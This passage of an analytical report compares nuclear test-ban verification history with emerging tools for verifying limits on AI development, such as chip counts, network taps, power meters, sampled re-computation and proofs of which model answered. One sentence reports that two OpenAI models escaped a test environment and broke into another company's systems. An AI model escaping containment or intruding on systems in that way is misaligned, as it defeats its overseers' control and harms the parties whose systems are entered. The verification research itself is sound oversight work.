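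Stations at Deep Springs and at Troy Canyon, 260 miles away, detected the Black Rock explosion, but the station at Nelson, 430 miles away, did not. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* reported that early results put the limit for high-frequency waves in Nevada at about 250 miles. A station in Kazakhstan with a range of 400 miles covers about two and a half times the area of a station with a range of 250, so a network in Nevada would need many more stations. Cochran concluded that the Russians would find it harder to monitor a ban than the Americans would.

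The organisers also said the results showed that a complete ban was verifiable, even if a country muffled a test by setting it off in a cavity. A rough calculation gives this some support. With a reduction as large as Sterling's, a one-kiloton test would look like one of about 14 tons, close to the size of these explosions. But the scientists knew when and where each explosion would happen. The experiments didn't test the harder task of picking out an unannounced explosion from thousands of earthquakes and quarry blasts.

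The project showed that Moscow would accept American instruments and scientists near its main test site, which made it hard to claim that monitoring from inside the Soviet Union was unrealistic. In April 1988, van der Vink's consortium and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to build a larger network. By 1993, the network had 11 stations operating in the former Soviet Union.

Cochran thought the project also changed the American case against a test ban. By late 1987, he said, officials had stopped arguing that verification was impossible and were arguing instead that the stockpile needed testing. People can hold both objections honestly, but the administration still opposed a ban after one of its main arguments weakened, which suggests that verification was never the deciding issue. The project didn't bring the United States into a test ban, and American testing continued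 until 1992.

The governments could have collected this evidence themselves but had not. The NRDC was able to collect it partly because seismometers could be placed more than a hundred miles from anything secret. It could not have answered the question about warhead reliability in the same way.

### The Stockpile Stewardship bargain

In September 1992, Congress forced a pause in nuclear testing. The law stopped American tests until July 1993, allowed up to 15 after that, and banned them from 1997 unless another country was still testing. President Bill Clinton extended the pause before the laboratories could carry out any of the 15.

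The laboratories now stood to lose more than their tests, because the Soviet Union had gone and no new warheads were in development. Officials were examining the laboratories' future in the mid-1990s, as the Department of Energy explained at the start of *The Los Alamos, Sandia, and Livermore Laboratories*. The department's answer was Stockpile Stewardship, a programme to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosions.

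Staff take apart a sample of warheads and look for signs of ageing. They test the parts separately and run computer models, which they check against data from old nuclear tests and new laboratory experiments. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's work, which became more important when neither could settle a disagreement with a nuclear test. The directors report every year on whether they can still vouch for the weapons. Members of Congress, in a letter to the president published by Vote Smart, describe these annual assessments as the replacement for testing.

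The laboratories had wanted much of this for years. To reduce the harm from tighter test limits, Miller and colleagues had asked in 1987 for more powerful computers, a large fusion facility and better facilities for studying how materials behave under explosive compression. Under the stewardship programme, Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, and all three laboratories got some of the world's fastest computers. By 1999 the programme cost about $4.5 billion a year.

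In return, the directors stopped saying that a permanent ban was unworkable. When Clinton announced in August 1995 that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, he said they had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent. He also promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if they could no longer certify an essential type of weapon. This was a much more generous version of Kennedy's 1963 promise to support the laboratories.

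The laboratories' support was conditional, which mattered when the treaty reached the Senate. The three directors testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought stewardship had an excellent chance of working but was not certain to. John Browne of Los Alamos worried about budget shortfalls and a growing workload. C. Paul Robinson of Sandia, who had led the American side in the threshold treaty talks, said giving up testing meant living with uncertainty.

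Opponents quoted these doubts. The directors then issued a joint statement that they were confident in a fully supported and sustained programme, although nobody could guarantee the stockpile indefinitely without tests. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 51 votes against and 48 of the 67 votes needed for approval.

It would be unfair to call the testimony sabotage, because senators had asked whether the programme was certain to work and an honest scientist couldn't say yes. The treaty had other problems too, since Republican leaders allowed little time for hearings and former defense secretaries, including Schlesinger, campaigned against it. More supportive testimony would probably not have won the 19 more votes the treaty needed.

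The bargain accomplished something, since the United States kept its testing moratorium after the treaty failed. But it also gave the laboratories a reason to tell Congress that they could manage without tests only if their funding continued, and Congress had few others to ask. The Energy Department's document also mentions a presidential instruction to preserve the ability to develop new weapons, so stewardship both replaced tests and kept open the option of an arms race.

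*Eternal Hunger* (Zupo, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, takes the argument about money further. It treats weapons development as the way Livermore secures its resources, and argues that the laboratories' influence over the ratification of New START helped drive a new arms race. Stewardship fits this theory poorly, because Livermore prospered for years without producing a new type of warhead. The laboratory seems to have needed a large and secure mission, which didn't have to include nuclear tests.

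### What did the Soviet laboratories want?

Far less is known about the Soviet laboratories. Their staff couldn't lobby a parliament or argue with the government in the newspapers, and much of the surviving evidence comes from later memoirs and from foreigners who met them.

Andrei Sakharov, who designed hydrogen bombs at Arzamas-16, is the clearest case of dissent. He recalled in his memoirs asking Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues and told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov was unusually famous and brave, so his objection is a poor guide to what other designers thought.

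Public statements by Soviet scientists are not much better evidence. In 1960 they told Western colleagues about plans for joint seismic research, and their government then denied having such plans. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, complained about this in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. In 1978 a Soviet newspaper mocked Donald Kerr for fearing that American bombs would decay without tests. Soviet designers may well have had the same worry, but they could hardly have said so in print.

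Soviet negotiators did defend one interest that the weapons laboratories shared. Until November 1977, they insisted that a test ban should allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, and the laboratories supplied the devices. American officials feared that such explosions could hide weapons tests. Brezhnev gave up the demand in a speech, which suggests that he could overrule the nuclear establishment when he wanted to. The record doesn't show how hard the laboratories had fought for it.

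Gorbachev's testing moratorium began in August 1985 and lasted 19 months, after which the Soviet weapons programme resumed testing. Van der Vink and Paine noted that Soviet weapons scientists warmly welcomed the American proposal for on-site measurements using CORRTEX. They speculate that these scientists, too, saw it as a way to relieve pressure for a complete ban. That is possible, but the scientists had other reasons to welcome the proposal, including the chance to meet their American counterparts. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Soviet negotiators mainly wanted to avoid offending Washington while they pursued bigger agreements on missiles and conventional forces.

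Public protest did more than the laboratories to end testing in Kazakhstan. In February 1989 two underground tests leaked radioactive gas, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov called a meeting in Alma-Ata to demand that the test site be closed. About 5,000 people came on two days' notice. The last test was that October, and the site closed in August 1991.

President Boris Yeltsin publicly supported a test ban, but in February 1992 he quietly ordered the Ministry of Atomic Energy to prepare for two to four tests a year at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, in case the moratorium ended. The ministry ran the weapons laboratories, but it isn't clear from the order whether they had asked for it.

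## What tools for verifying limits on AI exist, and who is building them?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have released a working tool that lets one party check whether another is keeping to a limit on AI. Anthropic has released a prototype that could become part of one. Engineers outside the large developers are testing other parts on small numbers of chips, and the remaining parts have only been designed or promised.

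An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce it by training, which means adjusting the weights over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference, and it can use the same chips. A limit could apply to either. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by a hardware engineering firm, gives three examples of claims that somebody might want to check:

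- these chips are only doing inference, not training
- the model running on them is a particular one that has passed certain tests
- training is following agreed code and data

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but an AI training run reveals little outside the building except heat and heavy electricity use. Most of the proposed tools therefore need the chip owner's cooperation.

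### What the developers have promised

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would help build the systems needed for a verifiable slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic mentioned the INF Treaty as a precedent, but noted that such systems had taken decades to build and added, "We don't have that long."

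On 28 July, staff of several competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Those who signed it included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

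In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing a three-step plan. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depend on other companies and governments.

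Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

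The accord had no dates until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has now agreed to do three things by 31 December:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that hires an auditor on 31 December will meet its audit commitment before the auditor has checked anything. None of the dated commitments limits how fast a company develops AI or gives it a way to check on a competitor.

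*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Such a law would create demand for verification tools, whereas the accord creates little.

### Evaluators inside a developer

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This is the one measure already in use. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six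 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

People can investigate things that no meter on a chip could measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, dealt with how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. That speedup is close to what Amodei wants to limit, and assessing it requires access to a company's internal information.

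Showing the evidence to anyone else is difficult. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. The public therefore saw the conclusions without most of the key evidence, much as an inspector using an information barrier sees a result without the data behind it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

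This arrangement is better than relying on a company's own word. But a competitor that slowed its AI development in return would have to trust METR's judgement, and a rival government would probably want to send its own evaluators. Anthropic also invited the evaluators by choice, and no law requires it to keep working with them.

Evaluators with this much access also have secrets to protect. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information.

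### Counting the chips

Anyone can copy data and software, but somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and power a chip. For this reason Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concentrate on the chips. A count could work like the accounts for nuclear material:

1. Chip makers report how many advanced chips they have made and who bought them.
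2. Owners declare where the chips are.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of the declared sites and count.
4. Governments look for undeclared sites with satellite images, electricity records and other intelligence.

As with plutonium, small percentage errors matter when counting large numbers of chips. Suppose chip makers have sold 2 million chips and the owners can't account for 0.5 percent of them, or 10,000 chips, because of breakages, resales and bad records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) aims to oversee any use of thousands of chips for several months, so a gap of this size would be a concern even if it had innocent causes.

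Missing chips are easier to find if they have to be kept together. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 10,000 of them need 15 megawatts. The biggest data centres use hundreds of megawatts and are easy to see from above, but a 15-megawatt site is less obvious. Harack and colleagues assume pessimistically that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, so they want verification to cover small data centres too.

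Counting chips at known sites requires no new technology and is the technical method closest to ready. No international agreement yet requires owners to declare their chips, and a count doesn't show what the chips are doing.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference put different demands on the cables between chips. In large-scale training, many groups of chips work on copies of the same model at once and have to exchange corrections to the weights regularly to keep the copies from drifting apart. In inference, a small group of chips can usually answer a question by itself, so only the question and the answer have to enter or leave the group.

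The difference in volume can be enormous. If a model has 400 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, a full set of corrections is 800 gigabytes. In the simplest form of training, each group has to share about that much after every step. By comparison, a 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes.

A treaty could use this difference by capping the speed of the connections between groups. At one megabyte a second, a group could still send more than 160 of those answers every second, but sending one set of corrections would take just over nine days. Training a large model takes many thousands of steps.

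In practice the gap is narrower. Developers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often. If Harack and colleagues' assumption about scattered training is right, a cap would have to be very tight. Some training also consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. At any given moment, most of the chips may be producing answers.

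A verifier could examine the traffic instead of capping it, using a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. They list analyzing the captured data as an unsolved problem, since nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm from it that the chips did only the work their owner declared.

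Power meters reveal less but are easier to install. Chips that train together tend to speed up and pause together, so their power use rises and falls in step. Power use for inference is more likely to follow customers' demand. A meter also measures total power use, which the owner's declarations have to match.

Suppose a data centre declares work that should have used 940 megawatt-hours in a day, but the meter shows 1,000. The extra 60 megawatt-hours could run about 1,700 chips all day at 1.5 kilowatts each. The owner might have left some work out, or the declared work might have run less efficiently than the verifier predicted. If the predictions are only accurate to within 10 percent, the verifier can't tell which. Baker and colleagues also list better predictions as an open problem. Both methods are still designs and early prototypes.

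### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier who knows what the owner says the chips did can repeat some of the work and see whether the result is the same. The method goes roughly as follows:

1. While the chips work, the owner keeps records of the inputs, the code, the version of the model and the results.
2. The owner immediately gives the verifier a coded fingerprint of each record, like those proposed for warhead records, so that any later change will show.
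3. Network taps make fingerprints of the actual traffic, so that the verifier can check the owner's records against something the owner didn't write.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some records at random. The owner couldn't have known which.
5. A separate group of chips that both sides trust repeats the work in those records and compares the results.

The verifier doesn't have to repeat much of the work. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

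1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that a single check finds a true record is 1 − f, and the chance that all n checks do is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1 percent of the records false, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one false record.

| Share of records that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
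| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A data centre that produces a million records a day needs no more checks than one that produces 100,000. Sampling suits limits on large-scale training because anyone who used a substantial share of a data centre to break the limit would have to falsify a substantial share of its records.

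The formula assumes that a repeat always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance that the 300 checks find a 1 percent violation falls from 95 percent to about 78 percent.

Honest records can also fail the comparison. Chips round their calculations, so the same work can give slightly different results on different equipment. If that makes one honest record in 1,000 look false, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The verifier can allow a margin of error, but a wider margin lets through more false records. Seismologists faced the same tradeoff when distinguishing earthquakes from nuclear tests.

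Sampling also can't find work that the owner never recorded. The verifier needs the taps and power meters to check that the records account for everything the chips did, and the chip count to check that there are no other chips elsewhere.

Amodo is building a pilot version of this system on one rack, or cabinet, of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's output despite small differences in rounding. It can show whether the parts work together, but not whether they would work across a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

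### Proving the result instead

Re-running an answer requires the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic published on 2 November 2026, avoids this with a zero-knowledge proof, which comes from the same branch of mathematics as the Princeton warhead method.

The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach to each answer a proof that a model with those exact weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A customer could confirm that a service hadn't substituted a cheaper model, and an evaluator could confirm that the public was getting the model it had tested. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, adds that regulators could check that a provider's chips were serving approved models.

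Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one chip, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the other costs:

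- about 39 minutes to prepare the model, once, for roughly 16 million requests
- about 19 megabytes for each proof of a 1,024-token request
- about 17 seconds to check a proof on an ordinary processor
- 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally

The last figure makes proving every answer impractical, but a provider might prove only a random sample, chosen after it had given the answers. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7 percent to its computing bill. The verifier could check 300 proofs in about an hour and a half. If 1 percent of the answers came from the wrong model, checking that many would expose the substitution about 95 percent of the time.

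The code is open source, and its builders used a formal verification language to prove the protocol's main security guarantees. They don't promise that the paper, the formal version and the working code match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand. The team wanted machine-checked proofs partly because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the system.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for verifying that developers comply with requirements to pace AI. That description is fair, because FlashProve works and one company could use it to check another's claim about which model it is running. But it covers only the answers that somebody asks the provider to prove. It doesn't show what the provider's other chips are doing, including whether they are training a new model. It also can't show that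 the approved model is safe.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Somebody has to own the chips that repeat the work. If the verifier owns them, the developer has to hand over its models and data. If the developer owns them, it could rig the comparison. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, which might stand in a neutral country:

1. Both sides inspect the building and its equipment, and guard it jointly.
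2. The developer sends encrypted copies of the sampled records.
3. The centre repeats the work and compares the results.
4. It releases only an agreed answer, such as "match" or "no match", and then erases the data.

The centre could be quite small. If it re-ran one record in 1,000, 20 chips could keep up with a data centre with 20,000 of the same type. Both sides could examine and guard 20 chips much more easily than 20,000.

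Examining even one chip is hard, though. Glaser's team tried to make a warhead checker trustworthy by using a 1970s processor design, but modern AI chips have tens of billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to scan a chip and check that its layout matches the published design. The two sides would also need to know that the centre had erased its memory. Amodo is working on memory wipes for purposes like this.

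Another option is to use security features inside the developer's own chips. These can make a chip start only with approved software and keep a protected log of what it runs. Simple versions are already common because they help protect against hackers. A well-designed version could give a more detailed picture than any other method, according to Baker and colleagues, but the verifier would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. The United States and China would each have good reason to worry about this with a chip from the other.

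No one has yet built a mutually verified data centre. Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, because they found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified. But they warn that people will probably be able to circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The two reports aren't fully independent, because Miles Brundage, who researches AI auditing, co-wrote both.

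### Who is building the tools

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the builders as a small group of engineers. Amodo, co-founded by Thomas Milton, designs the taps, measures power use and runs its pilot. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on racks of Nvidia H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This arrangement is a sensible way to find weaknesses before a treaty depends on the equipment.

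| Work | Stage | Builder or provider | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | In use | METR | METR's fundraising; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices |
| FlashProve | Released prototype | Anthropic, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare | Anthropic, at least for its own staff and fellows |
| Re-running work on a rack of H200s | Pilot being built | Amodo | Not named in Amodo's post |
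| Testbed for attacking the methods | Running | Lucid Computing | A government pays for the attacking team; Amodo's post doesn't say which |
| External auditors under the White House accord | Promised by 31 December | Auditors that each company hires | Presumably the companies |
| Mutually verified data centre | Design | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but that money also pays for research on what AI models can do and for investigations of AI incidents. Comparable figures are missing for the builders of taps and sensors, and, as the table shows, little is known about who funds them.

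More researchers are taking an interest. In May 2026 FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two research organisations, held a workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems for more than 100 researchers and engineers. It covered re-running computations, physical sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The Future of Life Institute initiated a workshop specifically on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. In an account of that workshop, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya acknowledges that working verification might not be enough to change the minds of governments, which currently favour faster AI development.

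The builders also don't know exactly what to build. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Deciding this is hard. Baker and colleagues note that a model could still be dangerous even if a verifier confirmed that it used less than a certain amount of computing.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that can be checked. It divides the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure. METR's work at Anthropic is an example of oversight, FlashProve produces proofs, and taps and sensors are infrastructure. The researchers consider the methods complementary, and say that they vary in maturity and need more testing. Cooperation between the two governments is at a much earlier stage. Amodei's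 November essay mentions a planned hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but wouldn't verify anything.

If governments agreed to pause training tomorrow, they would have to rely mainly on older verification methods. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with relatively little preparation, and intelligence agencies already know how to look for large construction projects. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's survey of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026) reasons that a pause now would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Inspectors can easily tell whether a data centre is running. The new tools would allow it to run again for permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, making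 a pause much less expensive.

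## Does the nuclear precedent support having AI developers build these tools?

Most of the tools for verifying limits on AI still need somebody to build them, and Anthropic has offered to help. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay that contains this offer, the company cites the INF Treaty as evidence that such systems are possible in principle. Scientific American described the treaty as a loose model and Anthropic's proposal as short on specifics. The essay doesn't discuss who built the treaty's instruments. Since weapons laboratories built many of them, a supporter of developer-built tools could argue:

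1. AI developers know what training looks like from the inside, run the data centres where somebody would have to test the tools, and hold the secrets that the tools must protect.
2. The weapons laboratories were in the same position, and they built verification tools that worked.
3. AI developers resemble the weapons laboratories in the ways that made this possible.
4. So AI developers can build verification tools, and they should.

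The claim that AI developers should build these tools needs separate support, because people who can build a check on themselves may still be the wrong people to do it.

### What developers know that others don't

The first premise is mostly true, but AI developers have less of a monopoly than the weapons laboratories had. Universities could not rent a nuclear test site, but they do train smaller AI models, and anyone with enough money can rent a rack of advanced chips. Amodo and Lucid Computing are running their experiments on such racks.

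Outsiders lack experience training models at the largest scale. A leading developer's engineers know how to spread a training run over tens of thousands of chips and how far they can compress the traffic between them, so they are the best people to ask how a company might hide training from a network tap or a power meter. Edward Teller's suspicion of a test ban led RAND to the decoupling problem, and a developer's engineers could find similar loopholes in AI verification.

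An effort run only by AI developers would leave out the companies that make the hardware, which also hold some of the necessary knowledge. For example, only a chip designer can readily add a protected activity log to a new chip. The Council on Foreign Relations article on Anthropic's proposal names Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the leading chip companies and TSMC of Taiwan as the dominant manufacturer. It argues that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring this supply chain.

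### Did the laboratories' tools work?

Most of the instruments did what their builders promised, but a verification system can fail even when its instruments work. A neutron counter from Los Alamos, for example, measures only the plutonium or uranium that is brought to it. The IAEA had been inspecting the nuclear facilities that Iraq declared, but in 1991 it became clear that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of them.

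Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives several explanations for this gap. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to notice secret facilities, thought most countries would find it too difficult to produce their own bomb material, and believed governments would never accept inspectors with wide-ranging access. After Iraq, the IAEA began using satellite images and taking environmental samples, and many countries agreed to give its inspectors more access. Even so, it is hard to show that a country has no secret facilities. In its report for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted the wider access.

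Mauricio Baker, who later led one of the main studies of AI verification, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear systems: the IAEA's stronger safeguards, the inspections under INF, START and New START, and the global network for detecting nuclear tests. That is encouraging, but few countries are known to have tried to evade these systems. Baker counts only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three missile treaties. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of having developed a missile that the treaty banned.

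A bigger problem with the premise is that the laboratories' most successful tools usually checked other parties. Vela satellites looked for other countries' nuclear tests, Sandia's neutron detectors measured Soviet missiles, and Los Alamos's counters went to civilian plants around the world. The laboratories therefore had little reason to make these instruments miss anything, whereas an AI developer building a tool to verify its own slowdown would have one.

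Anthropic's pledge partly avoids this problem, because the company wants systems that let each developer check that the others have stopped. If OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tools to check the other's data centres, the arrangement would be much more like the missile treaties. But each company would have to allow a competitor's equipment into its data centres.

### Baker's conditions for optimism

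Baker did his 2023 study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He looked at rules on very large training runs, checked through features built into AI chips, such as an activity log that shows signs of tampering. He went through what governments had worried about in nuclear negotiations and asked whether each worry would be harder to deal with for AI. Three looked most serious:

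- **Secrets.** Governments might have to reveal where data centres are and let inspectors near sensitive equipment. But nearly every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their missiles. In New START inspections, the host put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their details.
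- **Cost.** By his rough calculations, inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. This assumes that the rules cover only training in data centres and that ordinary consumer chips don't provide a way around them.
- **Legal powers.** Governments have no precedent for inspecting AI chips. But the IAEA also started small, with research reactors, and took decades to extend its inspections to undeclared sites.

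Baker concludes that these problems could be reduced to a level governments have managed before, but only if someone first develops secure and affordable ways to check the chips without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up a modest verification system early, with powers they can expand quickly when the politics allow it.

The first condition assumes a solution to most of the technical problem, a little like saying that governments could verify warheads if they had an information barrier both sides trusted. Baker also acknowledges that nuclear verification has no obvious equivalent to checking software or AI hardware. His study is better evidence that governments might accept such tools than that anyone can build them.

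His second condition is a good reason to start before the tools are ready. In the 1990s, the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Other changes needed each country's ratification, which took years longer, and they still don't apply everywhere. An AI inspectorate that began with chip counts and had the authority to add better methods later could avoid some of that delay. Developers can't supply this authority, because only governments can give an inspector a legal right to enter a building.

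### Can anyone measure AI the way they measure plutonium?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. They see no comparable way to predict whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers study a model's internal numbers to try to explain its behaviour, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

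This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what a model is able to do. It is much weaker against limits on computing, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice and mostly limited missiles, which they could count, because they had no way to count warheads in storage. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

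Physical measurements don't settle every dispute either. American and Soviet experts agreed that nuclear tests had shaken the ground, but they argued for decades about how many kilotons a given seismic magnitude represented.

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, still want AI researchers to take a leading role, because arms control specialists don't have the tools for this new problem. That supports part of the first premise. But they write about military AI and researchers in general, so their argument doesn't show that companies should be in charge.

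Software also differs from plutonium in that people can copy it. Even a very large model fits on a portable drive, and nobody could confirm later that its owner had deleted every copy, so verifiers would have to catch forbidden training while it was happening. In this respect, a limit on training is closer to a test ban than to a treaty on dismantling warheads. But Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

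The ability to copy software also helps the verifier. Under the Los Alamos scheme for warhead detectors, the inspector takes home a machine that is supposed to be identical to the one used in the inspection. An inspector who receives the source code of a verification program can take home a perfect copy and use a fingerprint of the code to check whether the developer is running the same version. The inspector still needs some assurance about the chip that runs the program.

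Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since the IAEA spends much of its time in civilian plants that handle material a bomb-maker could use. The paper is more persuasive about speed. Chemical weapons inspectors still mostly use procedures from 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its methods, with regular help from people who know how developers currently train their models.

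### State laboratories and private companies

The American government owned its weapons laboratories and was their main customer. It could tell Sandia to design a portal for a missile factory, and it could pay the laboratories to accept a test ban, as it did with Stockpile Stewardship. By contrast, an AI developer has investors who expect it to sell more AI, and a slowdown could cost it far more than a government research contract would bring in.

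McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, raises this concern about the experts, arguing that AI specialists who advise on safety are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programmes were. He also thinks the American government will hesitate to impose strict rules if it believes they would make the country lose its lead in AI. But he accepts part of the comparison with nuclear weapons. He suggests that governments could track AI chips somewhat as they track bomb material, and notes that AI developers have issued public warnings about their technology, as nuclear scientists once did.

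The laboratories lobbied for their own interests, so government ownership didn't make them neutral. But it let officials decide what an instrument had to do, as ARPA did for Project Vela and the negotiators did for the INF Treaty's neutron detectors.

AI verification has no customer like that yet. Companies choose which tools to build, and independent engineers are still asking which claims they should be able to check. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together. Those institutes could play the role ARPA played for Vela if they wrote the requirements and paid for the work.

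### Decades of preparation or months?

Anthropic says that arms control took decades to build and that AI doesn't have that long. The instruments themselves didn't usually take decades, although it was a long time before political conditions allowed some of them to be used.

| Tool | Starting point | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private seismic stations in Kazakhstan | Proposal, May 1986 | First stations set up that year | Months |
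| Neutron measurements for the INF Treaty | Treaty signed, December 1987 | Measurements at Soviet bases, summer 1989 | Under 2 years |
| Vela satellites | Expert panel's report, March 1959 | First launch, October 1963 | About 4½ years |
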